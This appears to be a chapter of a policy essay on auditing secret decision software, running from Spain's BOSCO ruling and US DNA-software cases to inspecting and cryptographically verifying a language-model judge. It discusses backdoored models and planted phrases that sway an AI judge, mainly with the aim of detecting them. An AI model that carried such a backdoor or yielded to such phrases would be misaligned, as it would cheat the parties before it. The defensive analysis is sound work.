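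Far fewer people received the discount than qualified for it. Civio, a Spanish non-profit that monitors public bodies, reported in *Being ruled through secret source code or algorithms should never be allowed* (2019) that 1.1 million of the 5.5 million eligible people received it. Civio blamed a complicated procedure, a lack of information about rejections, and the BOSCO software. *The social value of the freedom to study source code*, by FSFE, a group that campaigns for open software, gives nearly 1.5 million out of about 4.5 million. Neither source estimates how much of the gap BOSCO caused.

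FSFE describes a retired widow whom BOSCO automatically rejected, although she qualified even if her income was above the usual limit. Civio also found that the program required a form of consent from large families that the regulations didn't. According to Civio's *Towards transparency of automated decisions*, the organization revealed significant errors in 2019 without access to the code. It wanted the code to check for more.

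In September 2018, Civio asked the ministry responsible for BOSCO to release the program's specification, test results and source code. The ministry didn't reply. Spain's transparency council ordered it to release everything except the code, which the council considered protected by intellectual property law. The ministry then handed over a description of what the program does and a list of test cases, and Civio went to court for the rest.

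### The government's security evidence

The government relied on two security reports, which Spain's Supreme Court describes in some detail in its final judgment (Tribunal Supremo, *Sentencia núm. 1.119/2025*, 2025).

The first came from the official whose department runs BOSCO. He warned that an attacker with the code could search it for a flaw that nobody else knew about. The ministry's staff would struggle to notice the attack, and no antivirus software or patch would exist to stop it. The attacker could then read or alter applicants' records, which include their income, any disability, and whether they are victims of gender violence or terrorism. The attacker might also enter the ministry's other databases, mine cryptocurrency on its computers, or use its name for blackmail and phishing.

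In the second report, the National Cryptologic Centre concluded more generally that revealing source code makes any application's vulnerabilities more severe, especially if the application handles sensitive information.

A court in Madrid accepted this evidence in December 2021, and the National Court did the same in April 2024. Civio criticised the second decision in *The Spanish National Court again rejects opening the source code* (2024) and has since called the two reports bizarre, but the lower courts had some reason to rely on them. The official had answered questions at a hearing, and the National Court pointed out that Civio hadn't rebutted his evidence and could have offered technical evidence of its own.

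The lower courts also thought that Civio did not need the code. The first court thought the two documents already showed how BOSCO worked. Both courts reasoned that a decision is lawful because it follows the regulations, whatever program the authority uses, and that anyone wrongly refused could challenge the refusal.

That remedy is limited because an applicant who gets no reasons may not realise the refusal was wrong. The legal scholar Susana de la Sierra adds, in El Derecho's *El caso BOSCO ante la Sala Tercera del Tribunal Supremo*, that applicants would have to complain under consumer law. BOSCO's answer is an official step, but the electricity company formally decides whether to apply the discount.

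### Why the Supreme Court ordered access

The Tribunal Supremo could not reopen the facts, so it accepted that releasing the code carried some risk and asked whether that risk justified a refusal. Spain's transparency law lets an authority withhold information for reasons such as public security, but only where this is proportionate in the particular case. The judges found that the National Court had not assessed proportionality and had weighed nothing against the risk.

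The judges then reasoned that the Cryptologic Centre's report was too general to justify withholding the code. If releasing code makes any application more vulnerable, the report's conclusion applies to every program the state owns. Accepting it as sufficient would let the government refuse every request for code, which the legislature had not intended. The government needed to show what could go wrong with BOSCO in particular, and how badly. The judges thought that it had not described the risks well enough, and that the risks were in any case confined to one narrow program.

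In favor of disclosure, the judges counted the discount's importance to poor households and the lack of reasons given for refusals. A mistake in an automatic program is also repeated in every similar case. They held that the description of the program wasn't enough because nobody could use it to check in detail that the program's instructions matched the regulations. The code contained no personal data about applicants.

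The judges also argued that openness can make code safer. Officials who expect outsiders to read a program have a reason to build it more carefully, and independent readers may find flaws early enough for someone to fix them. The judges gave the example of Radar COVID, Spain's contact-tracing app, whose code the government had published. They cited no measurements and presented this benefit only as a possibility, to weigh against the equally general risk that the government had described. Anderson's equivalence result suggests that the two effects could cancel out. But the argument was enough to defeat a claim that publishing code can only do harm.

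Intellectual property did little for the government's case either, because copyright mainly lets authors recover their investment, and the state had written BOSCO to carry out a public duty rather than to sell it. Civio had also argued that BOSCO's code is in effect the regulation that applies to each applicant, and that Spanish copyright doesn't protect regulations, but the court rejected this. If the court had agreed, authorities might have had to publish the code of any program that turns a law into instructions, just as they publish the law.

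The order entitles Civio to the code but doesn't tell the ministry to publish it, so it is narrower than some descriptions suggest. While discussing copyright, the judges suggested that an authority could make the recipient sign an undertaking, keep the code confidential, or refrain from passing it on, but the order includes none of these conditions.

Civio still did not have the code at the end of 2025, according to its management report for that year. In August 2026 the Digital Freedom Fund, which pays for digital rights litigation, gave Civio €25,000 to record which public bodies were failing to comply with the ruling and to prepare two or three new cases. *Hidden automated decisions for social services* (Vink, 2026) describes the grant but mentions neither a handover of BOSCO's code nor any findings from it. The case therefore shows what a court will order, but not yet what people would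 find by reading the code. Civio did not have the code when it discovered the errors it has reported.

### How far the ruling reaches

FSFE points out that the precedent binds only in Spain. France has treated source code as a government document since 2016, and authorities must release it in some circumstances, but courts have sometimes blocked access. A Dutch court refused to release the code of an app that streams parliamentary debates.

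A more serious limit for an institution with a language-model judge is that BOSCO is a different kind of program. Its programmers translated regulations into instructions, so a reader can compare the two and see whether a retired widow qualifies. The code of a language-model judge doesn't allow this comparison.

Juan Pedro Quintana Carretero, the judge who drafted the ruling, acknowledges in *Transparencia y derecho de acceso a la información pública* that even with the source code it is hard to explain why a deep learning system reached a decision. He concludes that transparency matters even more for such systems, and that authorities may not use black boxes to decide people's rights unless they can explain the results effectively. Read strictly, this condition could rule out a language-model judge altogether, because the reasons it writes may not be what produced its decision.

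But he also says there are better answers than access to code. Most citizens can't read code, and a state that insists on publishing it may lose access to good suppliers. Where access isn't feasible, he wants authorities to be transparent in other ways, including checks by independent experts. This gives a court that buys its model from a private company more leeway on disclosure than the BOSCO ruling first seems to allow.

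Nobody has yet tested whether the ruling's reasoning extends to weights. Someone asking for them could argue, as Civio did, that the public can't check the program without them. The institution would have a better reply than the ministry had, because a litigant who has a language model's weights can search for wording that wins. The reports in the BOSCO case warned about intruders, and an applicant who reads BOSCO's code still can't change the income in the tax records.

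The institution would still have to prove that publishing its own system's weights would help attackers. It could have one team of testers search for winning phrases with the weights and another without them, and report how many each team found. The BOSCO judges wanted this kind of specific evidence. An institution that asserted the risk without such evidence would repeat the ministry's mistake.

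### Criminal defendants in the United States

Criminal defendants have a stronger claim to disclosure than a watchdog does, because the state is trying to punish them. Even so, American courts have disagreed about whether secret software must be disclosed to defendants.

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed a judge to consider a risk score at sentencing even though the scoring method was secret. Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to two charges connected with a drive-by shooting. A commercial program called COMPAS rated him a high risk for reoffending, and the judge mentioned the rating when sentencing him to six years in prison. The company would not reveal how the program weighed its inputs because it considered the method a trade secret. Loomis argued that he therefore couldn't check whether the score was accurate.

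The court answered that he could check the inputs, which were his own answers and public records, and that the judge had other grounds for the sentence. It also ruled that judges may not use the score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and that reports containing the score must include a warning to judges about its weaknesses, including the secrecy.

Checking the inputs doesn't reveal a bad formula. If COMPAS gave too much weight to age, for example, Loomis could confirm that it had his age right and still not discover the problem. The ruling also gives little support for a secret AI judge, because the court allowed the score only as one consideration among several, whereas an AI judge drafts the decision itself.

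In *State v. Pickett* (2021), by contrast, a New Jersey appeals court reversed a trial judge's refusal to give the defense a program's source code. Prosecutors wanted to use the program, TrueAllele, which estimates how strongly a mixed DNA sample points to a particular person, against a man accused of murder. His lawyers had asked for the code so that their experts could test the program's reliability before the trial judge decided whether to admit the results.

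The appeals court reasoned that a method can be scientifically sound while the program implementing it has mistakes, and it knew that reviewers had found problems in similar programs. To guard the company's trade secrets, it granted the defence access under a protective order, which restricts what the defence may do with the code. Only the defence's side saw the code, so *Pickett*, like BOSCO, is not a precedent for publication.

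The two decisions don't directly conflict. Loomis had admitted his guilt and was contesting one influence on his sentence, while Pickett was contesting evidence of guilt that the jury had not yet heard. The decisions also come from different states, and neither binds courts elsewhere. If a criminal court let an AI judge draft its findings, the situation would be much closer to the one in *Pickett*. But the defendant would need more than source code, for the same reason that Civio would.

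### Private arbitration

Neither line of cases helps the roofing contractor who loses $60,000 in a private arbitration because of a planted phrase. Freedom of information laws apply to public bodies, and the constitutional right Loomis invoked protects people against the state. The contractor can rely only on the contract and the arbitration rules, which in the AI Arbitrator's case give the parties no right to inspect the system.

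An American court can set aside an arbitration award that someone obtained by corruption or fraud, but under the Federal Arbitration Act the losing party must serve notice of its challenge within three months of receiving the award. A good backdoor could easily stay hidden longer. Parties who want a right of inspection therefore need to negotiate it before they agree to the process, when they have no particular reason to be suspicious.

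### The EU AI Act

The AI Act covers private arbitration as well as courts. Its list of high-risk uses includes systems that help judicial authorities research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a case. The list also includes systems that do similar work in alternative dispute resolution, such as arbitration, when the outcome has legal effects for the parties. A system like the AI Arbitrator would probably count as high-risk if a provider offered it in the EU. Software that only does clerical work, such as removing names from judgments, would not.

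Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, document the design and the training data, keep logs, and make human supervision possible. They must also take suitable measures against poisoned training data and against inputs designed to cause errors. An institution could cite this last duty to justify keeping its weights secret.

As passed in 2024, the Act applied these duties from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them for uses of this kind, to 2 December 2027 at the latest. An institution should therefore check the amended text before relying on either date.

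The Act gives different people different information:

| Who | What they can get |
|---|---|
| The public | An entry in an EU database with a short description of the system |
| A person whom a decision seriously affects | An explanation of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision |
| The court or arbitration body that uses the system | Instructions covering accuracy, known risks and human supervision |
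| The national supervisory authority | The technical documents and training data, and the source code on two conditions |
| The European Commission | Access to an underlying general-purpose model, including its source code, if documents prove insufficient or to investigate risks on an EU-wide scale |

Neither the parties nor the public can demand the code under the Act, as Quintana Carretero stresses. The national authority can, if it gives reasons, needs the code to assess whether the system complies with the Act, and has either exhausted tests, audits and checks of the provider's documents or found them insufficient. It must keep what it learns confidential.

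These conditions suit a search for ordinary errors better than a search for backdoors. An authority that suspects a backdoor can fairly say that testing is insufficient, but it needs some reason for the suspicion. The provision mentions source code but not weights, which leaves some doubt about whether it covers the most important part of a language-model judge. Before an AI justice system goes into use, its provider can assess compliance itself, without an outside inspector.

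The Act may nevertheless weaken future requests like Civio's. The Spanish judges considered openness especially important because no independent authority was supervising programs like BOSCO. Spain now has an agency that supervises AI. Quintana Carretero notes that the agency's statute lets it examine public bodies' systems and issue binding reports on whether those systems may stay in use. A ministry could argue that the agency's confidential inspection makes it unnecessary to release the code to a watchdog group like Civio.

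That argument would work better for a language-model judge than for BOSCO. The AI Act isn't meant to cover programs that only carry out rules written by people, and lawyers disagree about whether BOSCO counts as AI. If it doesn't, the Act's supervisors have no power over programs like it, whose code is the easiest for outsiders to check. A freedom of information request may then remain the best way to get BOSCO's code checked.

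## Inspection by chosen experts instead of the public

American protective orders and the EU's AI Act both allow restricted inspection, in which a few chosen people examine a program under confidentiality terms while it stays secret from everyone else. An institution can arrange this for an AI judge without waiting for a court order. The inspectors look for backdoors while the weights stay hidden from litigants.

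Governments have relied on similar inspections of lottery machines, voting software, DNA analysis and breath tests. All of these ran on ordinary code, which people can read. Inspectors who miss flaws in ordinary code will probably miss more in a language model.

### The terms of an inspection

The institution has to decide who picks and pays the inspectors, what they may examine, how long they have, whether they may publish their findings, and who must act on them. A bad decision on even one of these can make the inspection worthless.

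Owners often have a say in who inspects their code. *Gaming Device Control Programs*, the standards of Ontario's gambling regulator, AGCO, allows a supplier to authorise the person who certifies the independent review of its source code, provided that person wasn't directly involved in developing the machine. Under that wording, a colleague from another team could qualify. The supplier can use an accredited laboratory instead, but a laboratory that depends on suppliers for its fees has some reason to stay on good terms with them.

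Access can be too narrow to be useful. In two cases involving TrueAllele, the DNA program in *Pickett*, the defence teams could at first view the code only on a read-only iPad and take notes only with pen and paper. The Next Web (2021) reports that they later won an electronic copy that they could run and test. Reading alone would not work for an AI judge, because inspectors have to run the model, measure its internal activity and train copies of it further.

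They also need time. In the British auditing game, 160 person-hours, a week's work for a team of four, were not enough.

### Hot Lotto

Eddie Tipton was the information security director of the Multi-State Lottery Association, which ran the Hot Lotto game for several American states. In December 2010, the game drew the numbers on a ticket he had bought, worth $14.3 million. According to Security Affairs' *Security director hacked lottery*, he had manipulated the draw with a malicious DLL, a file of code that other programs load.

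The planted backdoor took over only in the evening on three dates a year, and only if the date fell on a Wednesday or Saturday. On average, less than one evening a year met all these conditions.

Gaming Laboratories International's *GLI Standards Composite Submission Requirements Version 1.2* (2016) describes how one large testing laboratory examines random number generators. The laboratory reviews the source code, analyses the output statistically and verifies the software. The document was published after the rigged draw and doesn't describe the inspection of Tipton's machine, but it helps show which kinds of checks his code could have passed. A statistical test on a randomly chosen day had about a 1 in 400 chance of falling on a date when the code was active. Even then the numbers would probably have passed, because they came from a standard formula whose output looks random to anyone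 who doesn't know its starting value. Only someone who read the code, or compared the files with a clean copy, was likely to detect the rigging.

Accounts differ on why inspection didn't catch the planted code. Prosecutors first said that it was installed after an outside firm's audit, which would mean that the inspectors examined a clean program and nobody checked that it stayed in use. In later accounts, the code was already in the software that a testing laboratory certified, which would mean that the inspectors missed it. An institution has to guard against both failures.

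Lottery officials instead became suspicious because someone tried to collect the prize through lawyers without naming the buyer. Tipton's acquaintances then recognised him in a shop's video of the purchase. Investigators later found the code on an old machine that Wisconsin had kept. In 2017 Tipton confessed to rigging draws in five states.

Publishing the generator's code would probably have done the lottery little harm. A well-designed generator takes its randomness from a physical source, so its numbers stay unpredictable even when everyone knows the program. Readers could have asked why a random number generator was checking the date. But dishonest readers could have worked out which evenings to buy tickets for, and publication would have achieved nothing if Tipton changed the files afterwards.

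### The Swiss voting system

Swiss Post, the national postal company, offered an online voting system built by the Spanish company Scytl. Four cantons had used one version since 2016. Swiss Post wanted approval for a new version, which was supposed to let auditors prove that nobody had altered the votes. Swiss law made the cantons responsible for having an independent body check such systems, and required publication of the new version's source code. The code had already passed certification when Swiss Post published it on 7 February 2019, according to International Post Corporation's *Error in the source code discovered and rectified* (2019).

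Five weeks later, *Ceci n'est pas une preuve* (Lewis, Pereira and Teague, 2019) showed that an insider could change votes and still produce a proof that passed every check. The researchers Thomas Haines and Rolf Haenni had each found the same flaw independently.

The flaw was in the step that mixes the encrypted votes so that nobody can link a vote to a voter. Each mixing server must prove that the votes it passes on are the ones it received. The proof uses commitments, which fix a value without revealing it. In simplified form, the server commits to a value *a* by picking a random number *r* and publishing *c* = *H*^*r* × *G*^*a*, where *H* and *G* are public numbers. The server should then be unable to claim that it committed to a different value.

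This works only if nobody knows how *G* relates to *H*. If a server knows a number *e* such that *G* = *H*^*e*, then *c* is *H*^(*r* + *ea*), and the server can present *c* as a commitment to another value *b* by replacing *r* with *r* + *e*(*a* − *b*). With *e* = 5, for example, a commitment to 1 with *r* = 10 is also a commitment to 2 with *r* = 5, since both equal *H*^15. Scytl's code had each server choose a random *e* and calculate *G* from it. An honest server would then erase *e*, but no auditor could tell if a dishonest one kept it.

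Scytl had a formal proof that the system was secure. Lewis and colleagues saw no reason to think it contained an error, but the proof assumed that the mixing step was sound and didn't model how the servers chose these numbers. They found no sign that anyone had planted the flaw, but added that anyone who wanted to plant one would do best to make it look like an accident.

The certifiers had also missed the flaw. In the Swiss Federal Chancellery's *Redesign and relaunch of trials* (2020), the officials responsible for online voting concluded that their existing checks were not effective enough. More than 3,000 hackers signed up for or took part in a public contest to break into the system, but the Chancellery's *Federal Chancellery to review e-voting* (2019) counts only 16 accepted findings, all breaches of best practice without major risk. People who read the code and the documents found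 the serious flaws.

Anyone who registered for Swiss Post's code had to agree not to publish a vulnerability until 45 days after the last communication with the owners about it. Read literally, this lets the owners postpone publication by sending another email. But Lewis and colleagues, who found the flaw, hadn't accepted these terms. They used one of the copies of the code circulating online.

*How not to prove your election outcome*, by Haines, Lewis and colleagues, describes further flaws. One affected the older version, which the four cantons were already using, and Swiss Post withdrew that version from the vote in May 2019. Another was in a system used for a state election in New South Wales, Australia. The Swiss authorities found no sign that anyone had manipulated an earlier vote. Haines and colleagues point out that many other countries buy from the same vendor but don't publish their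 code.

Publishing the code carried some risk because it came out three days before a national vote in which cantons used the older version. A dishonest reader who worked quickly could in theory have exploited the flaw that the two versions shared. The mixing flaw was less dangerous to publish because only an insider could exploit it. Switzerland then had no online voting until 2023, partly because Geneva had also given up its own system, but the flaws and the costs caused that gap more than the publication did.

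### What Switzerland changed

The government then asked 23 experts how to inspect the next system. According to the Swiss Federal Chancellery's *Dialog with Experts 2020*, they advised against any confidentiality agreement for the source code and wanted people to be able to test the system on their own computers. They put little weight on certification and preferred a permanent bounty programme, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws, and examinations by qualified people commissioned by the federal government or an independent committee. Most also wanted the government to publish the examiners' reports, though some feared that poor reports would damage trust.

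The current rules follow much of this advice. According to the Swiss Federal Chancellery's *Examination of systems*, the federal government has commissioned the examiners since July 2021. Separate examinations cover the cryptography, the software, the operations and resistance to intruders. The government has published reports on them regularly, most recently in May 2026. The cantons must ensure that the code is public and a permanent bounty is available.

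Swiss Post also tried a bug bounty open only to invited hackers. According to its *Results from the private bug bounty programme*, it invited more than 1,500 people, who sent in 39 reports over nine months. Two described cryptographic problems that could have affected the checking or secrecy of votes, and these two reports earned €47,500 in total. SecurityWeek (2022), Swiss Post and Dauner's *Ensuring greater security* (2026) give later totals, and Dauner's *Hacker test passed* (2026) gives the results of the public test in July 2026.

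| Period | Reports | Rated high | Rated critical | Paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To January 2022 | 122 | 4 | not stated | €79,000 |
| To June 2024 | 344 | 5 | 0 | €193,950 |
| To July 2026, before the public test | not stated | not stated | 0 | about €246,000 |
| Public test, July 2026 | 85 | 1 | 0 | about 38,000 francs |

The rewards come to roughly €45,000 a year, less than the salary of one good security engineer and cheap for a national voting system. But the absence of critical findings doesn't prove that no critical flaws remain. The researchers who found the 2019 flaws did so outside any bounty programme, and people with their skills may care more about being free to publish than about the money.

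Besides paying rewards, the owner needs someone to read every report. Hackers submitted 103 to Swiss Post in the third quarter of 2025. According to Swiss Post's *Results from the bug bounty programme, update 30 September 2025* (2025), the company rejected 84 of them because it couldn't reproduce them or they described no vulnerability. The Swiss National Cyber Security Centre's *Bug bounty programme* lists 1,140 findings from 61 hackers across federal systems since 2022, and the government accepted 62% of the findings. The systems differ too much for a fair comparison, but a smaller group of hackers probably wastes less of the owner's time.

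An institution can also start with a small group and open up later. The bug bounty for swiyu, the Swiss government's digital identity app, was limited to invited hackers from July 2025. They found 12 vulnerabilities before it opened to the public in April 2026, according to the Swiss government's *swiyu bug bounty programme now open to the public* (2026). In Swiss Post's 2026 test, anyone could attack the voting system, but 20 selected testers could examine it in greater detail.

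### New York's DNA software

New York City's crime laboratory used its own program, the Forensic Statistical Tool, in about 1,350 cases between 2011 and 2017. The program compared the probability of the DNA evidence if a mixed sample contained the suspect's DNA with its probability if the sample didn't. The non-profit news organisation ProPublica found that a state scientific committee had unanimously recommended the program in 2010 without seeing its source code. For more than five years the laboratory refused to show the code to defence experts, even under a protective order.

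In 2016 a federal judge, Valerie Caproni, ordered it to do so in the case of Kevin Johnson, whom prosecutors had charged with illegal gun possession. The defence's expert, Nathaniel Adams, was among those who examined the code. The review found a function that the laboratory had never disclosed. Buckleton and Curran (2020) explain in *Clarification of the facts around locus dropping in the FST software* that the program ignored a location in the DNA if the frequencies of the variants found there added up to more than 97% in any of four population groups.

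The laboratory had changed the software in 2011, soon after first using it on real cases, and hadn't told the state commission. The laboratory later said the change didn't affect the program's method. The committee had approved the software before the change, so it couldn't have caught this even by reading the original code carefully.

Adams could not discuss what he had found because the judge's order barred the lawyers and experts from sharing or discussing the code, as ProPublica's *Federal Judge Unseals New York Crime Lab's Software for Analyzing DNA Evidence* reports. His criticism potentially mattered to everyone whose case had relied on the program, but only Johnson's lawyers could read it in full. The secrecy also hurt the laboratory. When ProPublica asked the judge to lift the order in 2017, the laboratory didn't object, and its lawyer complained that the blacked-out passages had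 worsened public misunderstanding of the code.

The judge lifted the order and ProPublica published the code, which let other people measure what the function did. Matthews, Babaeianjelodar and colleagues (2019), in *The Right To Confront Your Accusers*, ran the program with and without the function on the laboratory's own 439 test mixtures. The function dropped data in 104 of them (23.7%). They then compared 40 of the affected mixtures with 700 people whose DNA wasn't in them. In five of the 28,000 comparisons, the function turned a result that didn't point to an innocent person into one that did.

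Matthews and colleagues conclude that the function skewed results against innocent people, but their tables make the effect look smaller. The program wrongly pointed to an innocent person 23 times with the function and 23 times without it, because the function corrected about as many errors as it introduced. But nine of the 23 wrong results counted as at least "moderate" evidence with the function, compared with five without it. Gasston, Kruijver and colleagues (2020), in *An examination of aspects of the probabilistic genotyping tool*, built a near copy of the program and found that dropping a location favoured the defence on average in some of the mixtures they studied.

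So the undisclosed function may have done less harm than its critics feared, but nobody outside the laboratory could have established this while the order was in force. The laboratory had refused an earlier request for the code, saying that releasing it would endanger its computer security, much as the Spanish ministry did with BOSCO. It's hard to see what a criminal could have gained from the code, since people can't choose how common their DNA is. The main drawback of publication was that it gave defence lawyers new grounds to challenge old cases, and the city should have been willing to accept that.

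### New Jersey's breath test

In *State v. Chun* (2008), the New Jersey Supreme Court had to decide whether prosecutors could rely on the Alcotest, a machine that measures the alcohol in drivers' breath. The manufacturer, Dräger, regarded the source code as a trade secret but eventually let experts review it under confidentiality terms. The defendants chose one software firm, Base One, and Dräger chose another, SysTest.

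The defendants' firm criticised the general quality of the programming and argued that the machine was unreliable. Dräger's firm assessed it much more favourably. The review found a fault that could produce a wrong result when a driver had to give a third breath sample. The court accepted the machine as generally reliable, but required the state to correct the fault and allow for it in affected cases.

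Dräger might have lost some commercial advantage if the code had become public. Drivers would have gained little, since knowing the program doesn't change how much alcohol is in someone's breath. A driver who knew about the fault might have blown unevenly to force a third sample, but couldn't be sure the error would help.

The review had a great advantage over the New York one because it took place before a court that could order changes. In New York, Adams's report went to a judge who was deciding one gun case and had no general responsibility for the laboratory's software.

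### Captured and gagged inspectors

The best argument for restricted inspection is that it avoids the worst harm of publishing weights. Suppose that, in the earlier example, chosen inspectors raise backdoor detection from 20% to 50% and leak nothing. They then save an average of $1.5 million a year (1% × $500 million × 30%), before their fees. Publication does better only if repairs take less than about 10 days a year in total.

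Inspectors can also see material that an institution could never publish, such as past awards containing business secrets. A vendor that would never release its weights to the public might let eight inspectors study them on its own premises.

Critics reply that the owner may influence the inspectors to be lenient or forbid them to reveal what they find. If there is an even chance that a discovery never reaches anyone who will act on it, the $1.5 million falls to $750,000. Restricted inspection also creates a new danger, because an inspector who discovers a phrase that wins $60,000 cases could sell it, and few other people would know that it exists.

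The cases support the critics' point about capture, but they don't show that only the public can find flaws. The official inspectors of the Swiss system missed a serious flaw, and Hot Lotto's inspectors didn't stop Tipton. The defence experts in New York and New Jersey found real problems under strict confidentiality, because they were working for people who wanted problems found. Four cases are too few to settle the matter, especially since we know about them only because something went wrong. Still, who chose the inspectors seems to have mattered at least as much as how many people could inspect the code.

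### A scheme for an AI judge

An institution could therefore use two teams with opposing interests. For a construction judge, subcontractors' associations could name one team, and large contractors and their insurers the other. Each side has a reason to look for glitches that favour its opponents. A public body or an independent committee should pay both teams equally from a levy on the institution, so the institution can't replace a team that causes trouble.

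This leaves glitches that either side could use, such as a tendency to favor arguments that include tables of dates. A team might keep one of these secret to help its own clients. The contract should require inspectors to report everything they find and bar them, for some years afterwards, from working for anyone who appears before the AI judge. A team also has less reason to hide a glitch if the other team might find and report it.

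Both teams need the weights, training data, prompts, code and records of past cases. They should work on computers that the institution controls, because the Swiss code leaked despite its confidentiality terms. But the inspectors must be able to run their own tools and train copies of the model further. An institution that rents its model has to obtain these rights from the vendor before signing the contract, while it can still choose another vendor. Matthews and colleagues likewise recommend that public laboratories favour openness when they buy software, and that contracts shouldn't prevent outsiders from reviewing it or publishing the results.

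Suppose each team has four people for four weeks. That is 1,280 hours in total, or $256,000 at an assumed $200 an hour. If the institution changes its model three times a year and repeats the inspection each time, it spends about $770,000 a year, roughly half the expected saving in the example. A court system with 100,000 cases a year could afford this, but a small arbitration provider might have to share inspectors with others that use the same model.

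The inspectors should be free to publish their conclusions without the institution's approval, including a conclusion that they had too little time or access. They can withhold the exact wording that exploits a glitch until the institution has repaired it, but only up to a fixed deadline. That deadline should run from the first report, so that the institution can't extend it by prolonging the correspondence. *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025) proposes numbering AI safety flaws in a public record, as the software industry already does with security vulnerabilities. An AI judge's record could show when someone reported each flaw, what kind of case it affected and when the institution fixed it, without including the wording that exploits it.

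Somebody also has to be responsible for acting on what the experts find. The Swiss authorities decided to settle in advance which kinds of defect should trigger a formal response, who chooses the response, and by what criteria, including the risks of withdrawing the system. A court could suspend its AI judge immediately over a suspected backdoor. For a small glitch, it could send the affected kind of case to human judges until the glitch is fixed. An official outside the team that runs the AI judge should have to answer every finding in writing by a set date.

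Finally, the institution should offer a reward to anyone who reports a flaw, including losing parties, former employees and people with no connection to the system. A reward of $60,000 would match what the roofing subcontractor could win once, but not the $3 million that a law firm could win by using the same glitch in 50 cases. Still, the firm would know that any opponent or junior employee could report the glitch for money, which would make the glitch riskier to rely on.

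A bounty for glitches needs different rules from one for ordinary software. An institution that paid for every odd phrasing that sways the judge could run out of money without making the judge noticeably safer. It should instead pay for each new kind of glitch, with larger rewards for larger effects. Each report should include two versions of a case that differ only in something legally irrelevant. Because models sometimes change their answers by chance, the institution can run both versions 20 times or more and pay only if the judge's answers consistently differ between them.

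Even a good inspection covers only the copy the inspectors examined. The New York laboratory changed its program after the state committee had approved it, and according to one account, Tipton's code arrived after the audit. Inspectors of an AI judge therefore also need a reliable way to confirm that the model they examined is the one deciding cases.

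## Proving facts about a secret judge

If an institution published its AI judge's weights, anyone could check that the model in use is the one inspectors approved, but litigants would also have the weights. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) describes how an authority can keep its decision rule secret and still prove that it fixed the rule in advance and applied the same one to everyone. Kroll and colleagues call this procedural regularity and warn that a bad rule can also meet this standard.

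When they wrote, nobody could produce such proofs for a large language model. Working prototypes existed by late 2026, and *AViD Workshop 2026*, a report published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes proving which version of a model is running as technically tractable.

### Fixing the judge in advance

The institution first publishes a commitment, a short fingerprint of the judge's files computed by a standard program called a hash function. Changing one weight among billions produces a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same fingerprint.

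Before computing the fingerprint, the institution adds a long random number, the opening key, which it keeps secret. This matters most when the committed text is short. If a court left out the key when committing to a decision that could only be "claim allowed" or "claim refused", anyone could compute both fingerprints and see which one matched.

The commitment has to cover the prompts, surrounding code and reference documents as well as the weights. Otherwise the institution could change the outcome by rewriting one instruction. The institution also has to make the commitment before the first case. Kroll and colleagues imagine a corrupt tax authority that chooses its targets and then writes an audit rule to catch them. They suggest publishing the fingerprint somewhere with a reliable date, such as a newspaper or an official gazette.

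A commitment alone doesn't stop the institution from publishing the fingerprint of a meaningless file, or from destroying the real one. If the真 file were missing, a court could punish the institution and assume the worst about what the file contained, but nobody would know how the judge had worked. Proofs for individual decisions solve the problem of a meaningless file, because the institution couldn't use one to produce a valid proof. To guard against destruction, the institution could leave an encrypted copy of the real file with someone independent.

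### Random choices

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, and a dishonest court could take advantage of this. Suppose the roofing subcontractor's bad claim wins in 10% of runs. An official who secretly runs the judge 20 times on the case has an 88% chance of getting at least one award for the subcontractor.

To prevent this, the program should derive all its random choices from one recorded number, the seed. Anyone with the same seed and files can then repeat the run. The program for the US diversity visa lottery, which grants 50,000 visas a year, apparently took random numbers from the computer's operating system instead, so nobody could repeat a draw.

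The court must not be able to choose the seed either. It can combine the case number with a random value that an outside body publishes after the parties have finished filing. For example, the US standards agency NIST publishes such values every few minutes. The court has to assign the case number and name the value's publication time beforehand, or it could try several of each until it got a seed it liked. Kroll and colleagues recommend mixing several sources, noting that some people distrust NIST because US intelligence probably put a backdoor in one of its random number standards.

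### What the losing party can check

Suppose a court publishes its judge's fingerprint on 1 March. The subcontractor sues in May, and both sides finish filing on 10 June. The court takes its random value on 11 June, runs the judge, and orders the contractor to pay $60,000. It sends both parties the award and a proof.

The scheme of Kroll and colleagues uses separate commitments to the decision rule, the documents and the outcome, and proves that the committed rule, applied to the committed documents, gives the committed outcome. The contractor already has the documents and the award, so only the rule stays hidden from it. The public sees only the commitments and the proof, which keeps the parties' business secrets safe.

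| What the contractor checks | How | What a match rules out |
|---|---|---|
| The judge's fingerprint | Compares it with the one published on 1 March | A judge that someone altered for this case |
| The documents | Computes their fingerprint from its own copies | A missing exhibit or an added page |
| The seed | Combines the public value with the case number | Repeated runs until one side won |
| The proof | Runs a checking program on an ordinary computer | A different model, or an award that someone edited afterwards |

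The contractor can make these checks without seeing the judge's weights. If an appeal court later orders the institution to disclose the judge, the contractor's experts can compare the released files with the March fingerprint to confirm that they are examining the judge that decided the case. New York's defence experts had no such assurance about the DNA program, which the laboratory changed after the program was approved.

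The proof must also cover the step that turns the filed documents into text for the model, since a rigged program could drop an exhibit there. If a person signs the decision, as in the AI Arbitrator, the proof covers only the software's draft. The institution could make a cryptographic commitment to the draft before the arbitrator opens it. The parties still wouldn't see the draft, but a court could later order the institution to reveal it and could then see what the arbitrator had changed.

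### Zero-knowledge proofs of a decision

The contractor can check billions of calculations without repeating them because two different polynomials of degree *d* can agree at no more than *d* points. The institution writes the judge's calculation as a set of equations and encodes them in polynomials, so that any false equation changes a polynomial almost everywhere. The checking program tests the result at a few random points. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) draws most of these points from a set of about 2¹²⁴, so a cheat has almost no chance of being tested at the few where the polynomials agree.

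In a zero-knowledge proof, the institution also masks the values it reveals with random numbers, so that the contractor learns nothing about the weights from them. The contractor has to trust the cryptography and the checking program, but not the institution, the vendor or a chip maker.

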